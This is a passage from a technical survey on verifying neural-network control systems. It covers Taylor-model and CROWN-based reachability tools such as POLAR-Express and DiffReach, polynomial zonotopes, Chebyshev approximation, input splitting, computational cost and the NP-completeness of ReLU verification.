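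Σ f(a + (i/k)(b − a)) · C(k, i) · sⁱ(1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with s = (x − a)/(b − a),

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. The fit requires only that f be continuous, so it works for relu, which has no Taylor series at its kink.

To bound the error, ReachNN can measure the difference between the network and the polynomial at sample points, then add the most that this difference could change between samples. This requires a Lipschitz constant for each function, which limits how fast the function can change. On [−1, 1] the Bernstein polynomial of π is −x at every order, so the measured difference is zero. Both functions have slopes of magnitude at most 1, so the difference changes by at most 2 per unit of x. With 100 samples spaced 0.02 apart, every state is within 0.01 of a sample, so the error is at most 0.02. The next state is then at most 0.51, which proves the rule x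 ≤ 0.6.

With 100 samples per variable, six variables require 10¹² samples. Wang and colleagues say that such methods can't handle more than a few dimensions.

The alternative is to pass a Taylor model through the network layer by layer. Each linear layer needs only additions and multiplications by constants. At each activation function, the tool fits a polynomial in one variable, bounds its error, and composes the result with the incoming model. The number of fits depends on the number of units. Verisig 2.0, the successor to the tool by Ivanov and colleagues, works this way for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. POLAR and its faster version, POLAR-Express, also handle relu.

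POLAR-Express uses a short rule for relu. Because relu is convex, its Bernstein polynomial q never lies below it, and when the input interval contains zero, the largest gap is q(0), at the kink. The tool lowers q by half of this gap and uses ±½q(0) as the remainder. On [−1, 1], the order-1 polynomial is ½x + ½, and the result is the pair of parallel lines ½x and ½x + ½ that gave the affine bounds with α = ½. Higher orders bend the polynomial towards the kink. Applying the rule to both units of the running example gives:

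| Order | Model of π(x) | Upper end of the next state | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x ± 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −x ± 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 4 | −x ± 0.1875 | 0.59375 | 0 |

Taylor models of order 4 are enough to prove the rule. The curved terms of the two units cancel, but their remainders add up because the tool treats the remainders as independent errors.

For other activation functions, POLAR-Express tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder after composition. The polynomial with the smaller approximation error can still give the larger remainder, since its coefficients may magnify the remainder of the incoming model.

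Wrapping also enlarges remainders as they pass through many layers. POLAR-Express avoids much of this by storing each remainder box with the matrix that later layers apply to it, and multiplying the matrices before computing an interval. This is like composing two turns of the square in the previous section. The computation then grows quadratically with the number of layers rather than linearly.

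Wang and colleagues tested how much it matters to track the action's dependence on the state, using 30 verification problems with up to 12 state variables. POLAR-Express, which tracks this dependence, resolved all 30, proving the property in 26 cases and disproving it in 4. Flow* combined with α,β-CROWN resolved 2. α,β-CROWN bounds networks tightly, but it passed only a range of actions to the flowpipe. Both methods used similar techniques for the physics, so most of the difference probably came from passing only that range. Verisig 2.0, which also tracks the dependence, produced nearly the same sets as POLAR-Express on small problems with smooth networks, but on those with six or more variables its sets were much looser or covered fewer steps.

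### DiffReach

CROWN's backward procedure usually gives tighter affine bounds on a large network than passing linear models forward through it. High-order Taylor models can be tighter, but they need a lot of computation when there are many variables, because a full fourth-order polynomial in 72 state variables and time has about 1.35 million coefficients for each state variable. DiffReach, the 2026 tool by Shen and Chou, combines CROWN with Taylor models small enough for a graphics processor, which works best on arrays of fixed size.

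Its models have a fixed shape. The simpler version is

c + Az + I,

where z contains the normalized starting state and the time τ, c is a constant vector, A is a matrix and I is the remainder. The "quasi-quadratic" version adds a term Bτz, which includes products of time with each state variable and the square of time, but no products of two state variables. Storage grows with the square of the number of state variables in both.

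The equation ẋ = −x shows what the extra term does. With x₀ = 1 + 0.1z, the order-2 polynomial is

1 + 0.1z − t − 0.1zt + 0.5t² + 0.05zt².

An affine model has to put the last three terms into its remainder, where they can add up to 0.0145. The quasi-quadratic model leaves out only 0.05zt², which is at most 0.0005.

DiffReach computes each flowpipe step with Picard iteration and a remainder check, as Flow* does, but it passes the state to CROWN in a new way. CROWN takes a box as input, and earlier methods typically put a box around the Taylor model at this point. DiffReach instead writes the state as c + Az + r, where r is an error within the remainder, and adds this formula to the front of the network. The inputs of the extended network are z and r, which range over a box. CROWN bounds this network with lower and upper functions that share the same slope, so the result is again a Taylor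 model in z. This preserves the correlations between state variables and the dependence of the action on the starting state. The same method works when the dynamics are also a network.

Every operation is differentiable, so the tool can compute how the size of the reachable set changes with the actions or with a network's weights. A planner or training procedure can then reduce that size by gradient descent.

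Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with two other tools over 10 steps from 128 random starting sets:

- For a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than CROWN applied across all the time steps together, and its sets were only slightly looser.
- For a quadrotor with known equations, immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser and had infinite volume in up to 95% of cases. Cutting each starting set into 64 pieces still left them loose.

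The largest test had 72 state variables and modelled six quadrotors flying in different directions while spring-like forces pulled them towards the centre of the swarm. With an uncertainty of 0.05 in each position and velocity, DiffReach took about 0.2 seconds to enclose 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Simulations can only underestimate the true range, so the average overestimation is at most this factor.

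A robot arm with 10 joints and 40 state variables was harder to bound tightly. The computed range for the arm's tip was 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 in simulation. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range only to 0.74 by 0.90. The number of state variables alone doesn't reliably predict how tight the bounds will be, because a swarm whose members interact weakly is easier to bound than an arm in which every joint moves all the later ones.

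Long horizons are the main weakness. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median ratio of enclosure volume to sampled volume was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times that horizon. These medians exclude runs whose enclosures became infinite, which made up 42% of all runs at the longest horizon. Splitting each starting set into 8 pieces along the three angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

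Shen and Chou also used DiffReach for planning, with much smaller models than the swarm's. One task was to push a T-shaped object around a forbidden area, using a five-variable model. The other was to fly a single quadrotor past a spherical obstacle, using a three-variable model of its position. Their planner samples many sequences of actions, computes the reachable sets for each, and penalizes the sequence if a set is unsafe or too large. It can then improve the best sequence by gradient descent. It carries out the first few actions and plans again from the new state.

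This planner did about as well as an ordinary one under small disturbances and succeeded more often under larger ones, especially on the quadrotor task. In one failure of the ordinary planner, the pusher came too close to the T, touched it by accident and could not recover. On a real Kuka robot arm, this planner ran about 10 times per second, or 5 with gradient descent, but that demonstration had no measured success rate. The enclosures hold only for the learned dynamics, which can differ from those of a real push.

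### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope is another way to describe a curved set with polynomials. It consists of all the points

c + Σ (product of powers of α₁, …, αₚ) · gᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ,

where c is a centre, the vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are called generators, and every α and β ranges over [−1, 1]. Several terms can share the same α, which is how the set expresses relations between state variables. The points (α, α²), for example, form a piece of a parabola that a polynomial zonotope represents exactly. The smallest box around it is [−1, 1] × [0, 1], which includes the distant corner (1, 0).

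The β terms act as a remainder, but they can point in any direction, while the remainder of a Taylor model is an axis-aligned box. Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are exact until the tool has to drop terms to save memory. However, Wang and colleagues note that the α's are not the initial state variables. A polynomial zonotope therefore encloses the states the system can reach, but it doesn't map each initial state to the state it leads to, which a Taylor model does approximately.

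Both need a polynomial for every sigmoid, fraction or other non-polynomial function, and most tools use a Taylor series. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this sets a hard limit on the width of the set. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±πi. Its Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only for |x| < π, and beyond that a higher degree makes the fit worse.

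A Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely near the ends, which keeps the largest error close to the smallest possible. It has no such limit, although wider sets need higher degrees. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
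| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.000000000058 |

The sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, so the Taylor fits are useless there. Controllers that switch smoothly between two modes often use a sharper sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)) with a small τ. For a set centred on the switching point, the Taylor series then converges only within a distance πτ of the centre, so Taylor series do worst where the controller switches between modes.

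The benefit in a closed loop is much smaller than the table suggests. At degree 4, the largest starting sets that the Chebyshev version could propagate to the end of the run were 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide as with Taylor series for a cart system with sigmoid or tanh controllers, and 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide for a pendulum and two oscillators. For polynomial dynamics the results were identical, since neither method has anything to approximate. Xie and Alanwar attribute the small gains mainly to their method enclosing the set in a box at each step, which soon loses more precision than the polynomial fit does. On the published benchmarks, with the usual starting sets, the two versions agreed to eight digits.

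Even a modest improvement can determine whether a proof succeeds. For an oscillator with a fraction in its damping term, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved the rule for all 100 steps from the same start. These results are for a discrete-time model. For a continuous system, a verifier would also have to account for the discretization error and enclose the motion within each step.

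### The last step back to a box

The formula A·c + |A|·r − b gives the worst violation of a linear inequality over a box, so a verifier usually puts a box around each flowpipe segment before measuring the violation. If the tool carries the Taylor model itself into the next step, this box doesn't affect later segments, but it can still make the reported violation far too large.

Take the earlier diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), now with a small error:

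x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5z, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5z + e,

with z in [−1, 1] and e in [−0.01, 0.01], and the same rule, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2. As before, the box around the segment has a corner far from any state in it, here (1, −0.01), and gives a violation of 0.81. Substituting the Taylor model into the inequality first gives

x₁ − x₂ = −e,

which is at most 0.01. The violation is zero.

The same substitution works for any linear inequality. If p + I is the Taylor model of the segment, then A·x − b lies in

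A·p(z, t) − b + A·I

for every state in the segment. The verifier adds up the polynomials, lets terms cancel, and only then computes an upper bound over z and t. That bound may still be loose if the polynomial is curved, but interval arithmetic at this point starts from a formula in which the shared terms are already gone. The extra work is one polynomial per inequality and segment.

The gain depends on the rule. An inequality such as x₁ ≤ 0.6 contains a single variable, so nothing can cancel and the tightest box gives the same answer. The cruise-control rule compares the gap between two cars with a multiple of the speed. This combines three variables, so the gain can be large.

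Obstacles with walls parallel to the axes need an extra inequality in the predicate. Suppose the diagonal segment has to avoid the square where x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.4. The segment never touches the square, but each wall gives an inequality in only one variable, so the rule for "or" returns a violation of 0.4 even with the Taylor model. Every state inside the square has x₁ − x₂ > 0.2, so the verifier can add "or x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2" to the predicate without changing which states are safe. The whole segment satisfies this inequality, so the computed violation falls to zero.

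## Tightness and how splitting improves it

A sound bound on the violation can still be far too large. Let V be the worst violation that any real run can produce, and let R be the computed bound. The gap R − V is never negative, and the bound is tight if the gap is small. In the running example V is zero, so the gap equals the bound, which is 0.9 with plain intervals and 0.15 with affine bounds of slope ½.

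Splitting can shrink the gap for any of the methods described so far. The verifier cuts the set of starting states into pieces, bounds the violation for each piece and takes the largest bound. This is sound because every starting state lies in some piece. The resulting bound is usually tighter because intervals, affine bounds and Taylor models all have smaller errors on smaller sets. However, the verifier must repeat the calculation for every piece.

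### A small enclosure can still give a poor bound

Papers often report the size of an enclosure instead of the gap. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses the excess width, which is the width of the computed interval minus the width of the true range. In the running example, plain intervals put the next state in [−1.5, 1.5], while the true range is [−0.5, 0.5], so the excess width is 2. Only the excess at the upper end, which is 1, matters for the rule x ≤ 0.6. The true range stays 0.1 below that limit, so the gap is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

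The two measures can disagree completely. The enclosure [−100, 0.55] is about 100 times as wide as the true range, but it gives a violation of zero, which is correct. For a system whose next states fill [0.58, 0.60], the enclosure [0.58, 0.65] is only 0.07 wide, but it gives a violation of 0.05 where the true value is zero, so the proof fails.

Volume can also make an enclosure look worse than it is. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) measures the extra area or volume of an enclosure relative to the true set. For random networks with 4 inputs and 10 outputs, its best method had an average extra volume of 552 times the true volume. Because volume multiplies the widths of all ten outputs, a box that is 1.9 times too wide in each output has about the same extra volume.

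### Estimating the gap

V is unknown for a real controller, but any violation found in simulation is a lower bound on V and therefore limits the gap. If no simulated run breaks the rule, the limit on the gap is R.

Sampling can also show that a specification is false, in which case no amount of splitting can prove it. Akinwande and colleagues ran the same sampler on 12 benchmark problems and concluded that 4 of the specifications do not hold, so they used those four only to compare the speed and tightness of the tools.

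Everett and colleagues estimated the true output set by exhaustive sampling, so their figures for the looseness of an enclosure can be too high but never too low.

An inner approximation is a set that contains only reachable states, so it gives a lower bound on V without relying on individual samples. For example, suppose a function f of one variable has a slope of at least a > 0 everywhere on [c − r, c + r]. Then f(c + r) is at least f(c) + ar, and f(c − r) is at most f(c) − ar. Since f is continuous, it takes every value in [f(c) − ar, f(c) + ar].

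In the running example, the next state has slope ½ for x in [0, 1]. With c = r = 0.5, the formula gives [0, 0.5], so the system can reach every state in that interval. On the whole box [−1, 1], interval arithmetic treats the slopes of the two relus as unrelated and shows only that the slope of the next state lies between 0 and 1. Then a = 0, and the inner approximation shrinks to the single point 0.

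Splitting also improves inner approximations. In an example from *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021), the inner approximation was empty without splitting and became useful with ten subdivisions. The paper warns against drawing one box around the inner boxes of several pieces, because that box may include unreachable states between them. The largest violation found in any of the separate inner boxes is already a valid lower bound on V, so the combined box isn't needed.

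### Splitting the running example

Cut the starting box [−1, 1] into N equal pieces of width w = 2/N. On a piece [a, b] with a ≥ 0, relu(−x) is zero and relu(x) lies in [a, b], so the action lies in [−b, −a]. Plain interval arithmetic then gives

x⁺ ∈ [a, b] + ½[−b, −a] = [a − ½b, b − ½a].

Since a = b − w, the upper end is ½b + ½w. It is largest for the rightmost piece, where b = 1, and no piece to the left of zero or across it gives a larger value. The upper bound on the next state is therefore 0.5 + 0.5w:

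| Pieces | Width of each | Upper end of the next state | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Ten pieces prove the rule. With N pieces, the upper end is too high by 1/N, so doubling N halves the error. The number of pieces a proof needs depends on the safety margin. Proving x ≤ 0.55 would take 20 pieces. The system also satisfies x ≤ 0.5, but with no margin, so no finite number of pieces would prove it.

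With affine bounds, one cut at zero is enough because both relus switch there. On [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], each relu is either on throughout or off throughout, so the bounds are exact and the next state is ½x. Its upper bound is 0.5, and the violation is zero.

In a network with several inputs, a relu usually switches along a surface that is tilted relative to the input axes, so no cut along an axis can match it. Some verifiers therefore split on the relu's own input, so that the relu is on in one subproblem and off in the other. Akinwande and colleagues note that this split may not tighten the bound by itself, because ordinary bound propagation treats each relu separately and ignores the new constraint at the others. β-CROWN includes the constraint in the bound calculation through an extra multiplier, which it optimizes together with the slopes.

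### How fast the error shrinks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate range functions with superior convergence order*, define the convergence order of an interval method. A method has order m if its error at either end of the range is at most Cwᵐ on every box of width w, for some constant C. Plain interval arithmetic generally has order 1, as in the table above. Centred forms have order 2. The best known of them, the mean-value form, encloses f on a piece with centre c and radius r in

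f(c) + F′·[−r, r],

where F′ is an interval that contains the slope of f throughout the piece.

The function f(x) = x − x² has a maximum of 0.21 on [0.2, 0.3]. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.3 − 0.04 = 0.26, an error of 0.05. The mean-value form uses the midpoint value f(0.25) = 0.1875 and the slope 1 − 2x, which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Its upper bound is 0.1875 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.2175, an error of 0.0075. Halving the interval's width to [0.225, 0.275] halves the plain interval error to 0.025 and quarters the mean-value error to about 0.0019.

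If a method bounds the higher terms of a Taylor polynomial with intervals, using a longer polynomial doesn't raise the convergence order above 2. Zhang and colleagues reach order 3 for functions of two variables by computing the exact range of the quadratic part and using intervals only for the rest. They also built forms of order 4, but found order 3 the best compromise between tightness and computation.

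These rates describe small pieces and are of little use for predicting tightness on large ones. They also get worse over time. *Interval centred form for proving stability of non-linear discrete-time systems* (2021) applies a centred form to many steps of a system at once, and finds that the resulting box approaches the tightest possible one as the starting box shrinks, but becomes more pessimistic with every added step.

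According to *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020), the mean-value form has order 2 if the interval for the slope narrows in proportion to the piece. Relu networks can violate this condition because the slope of a relu jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, however small the piece. In the running example, the mean-value form on [−r, r] gives an upper end of r, while the true value is ½r, so the error is ½r, which is only first-order. On pieces without a kink, the error is zero. As the pieces get smaller, a smaller share of them contains a kink.

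Xiang and colleagues prove that interval bound propagation through a whole network converges at a first-order rate. The excess width is at most γw, where w is the width of the input interval and γ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices and, once per layer, the steepest slope of the activation function. This bound greatly overstates the error because the proof counts the entire width of the output interval as excess.

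Rewriting a formula can help more than splitting. Harapanahalli and colleagues used their interval toolbox to bound (x₁ + x₂)² and its expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², on the square [−1, 1]². The factored form gives the exact range [0, 4] without splitting. The expanded form gives [−2, 4], and splitting the square into a 32 by 32 grid raises the lower bound only to about −0.24.

The main obstacle to splitting is the number of variables. Cutting each of n variables into N parts produces Nⁿ pieces, so ten parts per variable make a million pieces for six variables and a trillion for twelve. Halving the error takes 2ⁿ times as many pieces with a first-order method and about 2ⁿᐟ² times as many with a second-order method, which for six variables is 64 and 8 times as many. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) therefore recommends splitting for systems with few state variables, or with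 many variables of which only some are uncertain.

### Choosing what to split

Equal pieces waste work on states that pose no danger. In the running example, the verifier can instead halve a piece only if its own bound exceeds 0.6. The whole box gives 1.5, so the verifier cuts it at zero. The left half gives 0.5 and needs no more work. The right half gives 1, and the verifier continues to halve the rightmost piece until it reaches [0.875, 1], which gives 0.5625. The proof then consists of five pieces:

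[−1, 0], [0, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.875] and [0.875, 1].

Halving every piece repeatedly would require 16 pieces. If the safety margin were half as large, the selective method would need only one more piece, while the number of equal pieces would double.

This example is favourable because the next state falls steadily as x moves away from the worst start, x = 1. Near a smooth, flat maximum, many neighbouring pieces are almost as bad as the worst one. Suppose the next state falls by d² at a distance d from the worst start, and the safety margin is a small m. Pieces within about √m of the worst start then need an error below roughly m. If the error on a piece equals its width, covering this region takes about 1/√m pieces. If the error equals the square of the width, pieces of width √m are small enough, and the number needed to cover the region doesn't grow as m shrinks.

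Researchers in optimization call this the clustering problem or cluster effect. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) concludes that avoiding it requires at least second-order bounds. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020), the computation needed to find an optimum to within ε is polynomial in 1/ε with first-order bounds and generally proportional to log(1/ε) with second-order bounds, although the constant can be very large. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

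Xiang and colleagues use simulations to choose which pieces to cut. They sample the network's outputs and draw a box around them. If the computed output interval of a piece lies inside this box, cutting the piece further cannot shrink the final range, so they leave it alone. They halve the other pieces until these reach a minimum width. The samples affect only where the method stops cutting, so the result is sound even with few samples. For a model of a robot arm with two joints, the method used 397 pieces and gave the same range as 16,384 equal ones.

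Everett and colleagues always cut the piece whose output extends furthest beyond the sampled box. On one random network, two seconds of computation with CROWN produced about 280 pieces and an extra area of 1.8%, at least 79% less than with the original order of cutting. But this greedy order did worse on ten small networks with a limit of 100 bound computations, where its output boxes had an average extra area of 5.3%, compared with 1.2% for the original order.

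Both methods are designed to give a tight range, which may be tighter than a safety proof needs. In the robot-arm example, the horizontal position of the arm's tip had to stay above −14, and Xiang and colleagues kept refining until the lower end of their range was −12.03. Both methods also bound the network without the system it controls. In the running example, plain intervals already give the exact range of the action, [−1, 1]. If the samples include both ends of that range, the method stops before the first cut and the bound on the violation stays at 0.9.

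Harapanahalli and colleagues instead decide when to split a box by how much it grows in the closed loop. At the start of a control period, their algorithm follows the box for a fraction of the period and extrapolates. For example, if the box grows by 2% in a tenth of the period, its predicted width at the end is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, times its initial width. If the predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and halves the box in every variable. It therefore adds pieces only when and where boxes expand quickly. The new pieces can reuse the affine bounds that CROWN computed for the larger box, which avoids repeating the most computationally demanding part of the calculation.

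On a system with two state variables, this splitting rule gave a final area of 0.0075, compared with 0.0090 for equal pieces with the same bounding method, and took a little over half the time. A greedy simulation-guided method gave an area of 0.088, but it also bounded the closed loop differently, so the splitting rule may not explain the whole difference. For a vehicle with four state variables, the final volume was only 2% smaller than with equal pieces, and the computation took 22% less time.

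A limit on width does not depend on the unsafe set, so this algorithm may split a box that grows quickly but is far from that set. The user can partly correct for this by setting no limit for some variables, as Harapanahalli and colleagues did for the vehicle's heading and speed.

CLIPPER, the tool by Akinwande and colleagues, chooses cuts by their effect on the property to be proved. It discards each subproblem that already satisfies the property and stops if it finds a real counterexample. For the remaining subproblems, it uses gradients to estimate which cut would improve the bound most. Candidates include cutting the starting box, individual units in the network, or the state at a later step. After a cut at a later step, each piece covers only the runs that pass through it, and the tool recomputes the boxes from there. This remains sound because every run passes through at least one piece.

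Cuts at later steps can separate states that started close together. With 96 pieces in each case, allowing these cuts made the final sets smaller in volume than cutting only the starting box did, by a factor of 1.4 for a unicycle and 1.7 for a spacecraft-style attitude controller. Because the unicycle has four state variables and the attitude system has six, these ratios correspond to sides that are only 8% to 9% shorter. Allowing later cuts took 25% more time for the unicycle and 15% more for the attitude controller.

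### "Failing with Grace"

Vlantis and colleagues also choose where to split based on the unsafe set, and they use the resulting bounds to retrain the controller. They test this on a rectangular robot that moves through two rooms joined by a corridor. The robot's state is its pose, given by two position coordinates and an angle. They first trained networks to imitate 500 collision-free paths from a motion planner. These controllers have no guarantee away from those paths.

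The method first covers the safe poses with boxes, which the paper calls cells. For each cell it computes two footprints. The outer footprint contains every point that the robot covers in at least one pose in the cell, and the inner footprint contains only points that it covers in all of them. If the outer footprint stays within the walls, every pose in the cell is safe and the method keeps the cell. If the inner footprint crosses a wall, every pose is unsafe and the method discards the cell. It halves the remaining cells and repeats the test until they reach a minimum size, then keeps any that are still undecided.

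The second stage adds the controller. For each cell, interval bound propagation encloses the controller's actions, and interval arithmetic encloses the poses after one step. The method then measures how much of the outer footprint of these poses lies beyond the walls. If this area exceeds a tolerance, the method splits the cell, or removes it if it is already too small to split. If both halves of a larger cell pass, the method can merge them again.

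Vlantis and colleagues prove that both stages terminate within a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to 1/ε³, where ε is the minimum cell width. They also prove that for every remaining cell, the area beyond the walls after one step is at most the chosen tolerance, which was 0.01 in the experiments. If a model has other state variables, such as speeds, a second tolerance limits the volume outside their allowed ranges.

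This guarantee covers only one step and doesn't cover the removed cells. A robot that starts in a remaining cell could move into a removed one, where its next step has no bound. The guarantee would extend to all later steps if the next poses of every cell lay inside the safe cells, which is the goal of retraining.

The paper also states a limit on how far the robot's body can extend beyond the walls in the first-stage cells, but the proof contains two errors. First, it assumes that every mixed cell contains a safe pose. In a passage slightly too narrow for the robot, no pose is safe, but a cell's inner footprint can still fit. Second, when the robot turns by ε, the proof takes the distance moved by a point at radius r to be 2r²(1 − cos ε), which is the square of the distance. The correct distance is 2r sin(ε/2), or about 0.62r for the experiments' 36-degree angle threshold. Neither error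 affects the one-step bound, because the algorithm checks that bound directly for each cell.

For retraining, Vlantis and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss, which measures how well the network imitates the planner. The penalty is zero if the enclosed next poses of every cell lie inside the safe cells, and it grows with the part that lies outside. They ran 50 rounds, each of which refined the cells and then updated the network, and raised the weight of the penalty gradually from zero. The results for three controllers were:

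| Controller | Minimum cell width | Cells before → after first refinement | Fall in unsafe volume | Fall in number of violating cells | Ordinary loss before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers | 0.1 m | 5,434 → 6,990 | 84.6% | 31.6% | 3.42 → 3.67 |
| Three hidden layers | 0.25 m | 1,046 → 1,180 | 54.4% | 15.3% | 3.42 → 3.61 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.1 m | 5,434 → 5,536 | 30.9% | 9.5% | 3.53 → 3.79 |

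Using only the smaller cell size would take at least 14,000 cells, so the method used about 50% fewer for the first controller and 60% fewer for the third. Most of the saving came from the first stage, which uses large cells away from the walls and doesn't depend on the controller. The second stage added 1,556 cells for the first controller and 102 for the third.

The unsafe volume in the table is the volume of the enclosed next poses that lies outside the safe cells. Retraining reduced this volume much more than it reduced the number of violating cells, so most of these cells still violated the rule, but usually by less. Some of the reduction in volume may come from tighter interval bounds on the retrained networks rather than safer motion. Sampling the real next poses before and after retraining would separate the two effects. The controllers also differed in their final penalty weight,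 so the table doesn't show how much of the variation comes from cell size or network depth.

Retraining raised the ordinary loss by 6% to 7%. Vlantis and colleagues expected this, since the new objective prioritizes safety over imitation. In the sample paths they plotted for the first controller, the robot kept further from the walls after retraining and behaved much as before elsewhere.

The robot in these simulations can move in any direction while turning, and it has no momentum, so each action directly sets the change in its pose. A model with momentum would need three more state variables for the robot's velocities. Dividing each velocity into only ten intervals would multiply the initial 5,434 cells by 1,000, to more than five million, and the method would have to bound the network on all of them in every round of training.

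## What the bounds cost to compute

The computation an analysis needs is roughly the computation for one control step, multiplied by the number of steps and by the number of pieces the starting set is split into. The computation per step differs between methods by factors of hundreds, but the number of pieces can vary even more.

### The work in one control step

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor controller network with 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units and 3 outputs. It has 12×64 + 64×64 + 64×64 + 64×3 = 9,152 weights, and running it once takes one multiplication per weight.

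Interval bound propagation takes two multiplications per weight, one for the centre of the box and one for its radius. In practice, the slowdown can be more than twofold. *FullCert* (2024) reports that one round of training on handwritten digits took 2 seconds with interval bounds and 0.38 seconds without, because its library was less optimized than PyTorch.

CROWN runs a separate backward pass to bound each hidden layer, and each pass multiplies matrices by matrices instead of by vectors. *Certified but Private* (2026) gives the time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n units. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the time by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. In the quadrotor network, the product of the two 64-by-64 matrices takes 64³ = 262,144 multiplications, and CROWN computes it once for the lower bounds and once for the upper. A variant in *Towards Evaluating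 and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) stops each backward pass after a fixed number of layers and inserts linear bounds it has already computed. Its running time grows only in proportion to the depth, but its bounds are generally looser.

The cost of a Taylor model depends on its number of monomials. A polynomial of order k in v variables has up to

C(v + k, k) = (v + k)! / (v! k!)

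coefficients. At order 4, that is 15 for two variables, 210 for six and 1,820 for twelve. Each weight now multiplies a whole polynomial. Each hidden unit also has to apply a fourth-order polynomial to its input, which takes three multiplications of one polynomial by another. If the tool keeps only the terms up to order k, each of these takes C(2v + k, k) multiplications of coefficients, or 20,475 for twelve variables.

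| Calculation for the quadrotor network | Multiplications | Relative to one run |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network | 9,152 | 1 |
| Interval bound propagation | 18,304 | 2 |
| CROWN | 776,000 | 85 |
| Taylor models of order 4, six uncertain variables | 3.0 million | 325 |
| Taylor models of order 4, twelve uncertain variables | 28 million | 3,100 |

The counts assume that no coefficient is zero and leave out smaller tasks such as bounding the remainders. This benchmark needs six variables because the quadrotor's angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero.

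Computing the flowpipe can take more computation than bounding the network's output. With six starting variables and time, multiplying two order-4 polynomials takes 3,060 multiplications. If the equations of motion need 100 such products, and the tool evaluates them four times in each of ten flowpipe steps, one control period takes about 12 million more multiplications.

For exact methods, the number of on/off patterns can double with each unstable ReLU, so 20 unstable units give up to about a million patterns and 40 give up to about a trillion. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) summarizes an early comparison by Ivanov and colleagues, in which the time for their method with Flow* grew linearly with network size, while the time for an exact mixed-integer encoding grew exponentially.

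### From one step to a whole analysis

CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN with Flow*'s Taylor models, proved that the quadrotor meets its specification by splitting the starting set into 8×8×8×2 = 1,024 pieces and following each for 50 control steps. This requires bounding the network 51,200 times. At 776,000 multiplications per bound, the total is about 40 billion multiplications, or 40 seconds at a billion per second.

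The actual run took 3,466 seconds on a 64-core server. Most of that time probably went to the flowpipes, although optimizing the slopes would repeat some of the work on the network. For a quadrotor with a network of the same size, POLAR-Express took 1,007 seconds on a single thread. It spent 809 of those seconds on the network, because it passes Taylor models through the network as well.

### What NP-completeness means here

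Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether some input in a given box produces outputs that satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. If the inequalities describe unsafe outputs, a "yes" answer means that the network can produce an unsafe output for an input in that box.

The question is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a "yes" answer quickly when given a suitable hint. Here the hint is the list of ReLUs that are on. Fixing that list makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the input.

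It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because it can express 3-SAT. That problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The translation works as follows:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable.
2. For each clause, add up x for every plain variable and 1 − x for every negated one, and compute 1 − relu(1 − sum). This is 1 if the sum is at least 1, and less otherwise.
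3. Add up x − relu(2x − 1) over all the variables. This total is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Ask whether some input makes the total from step 3 at most zero and the clause values add up to at least the number of clauses.

Such an input exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every question of this kind in polynomial time. This result concerns the worst case over all networks and doesn't predict how long the computation will take for a particular controller. It also doesn't apply to interval or affine bounds, which can be computed in polynomial time because they are allowed to be loose.

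Marzari and colleagues point out that repeated splitting can require exponentially many calls to a verifier. Verifying relu networks is NP-complete, but no known result shows that every algorithm for it must take exponential time, since P versus NP remains open.

### POLAR-Express and its rivals in 2023

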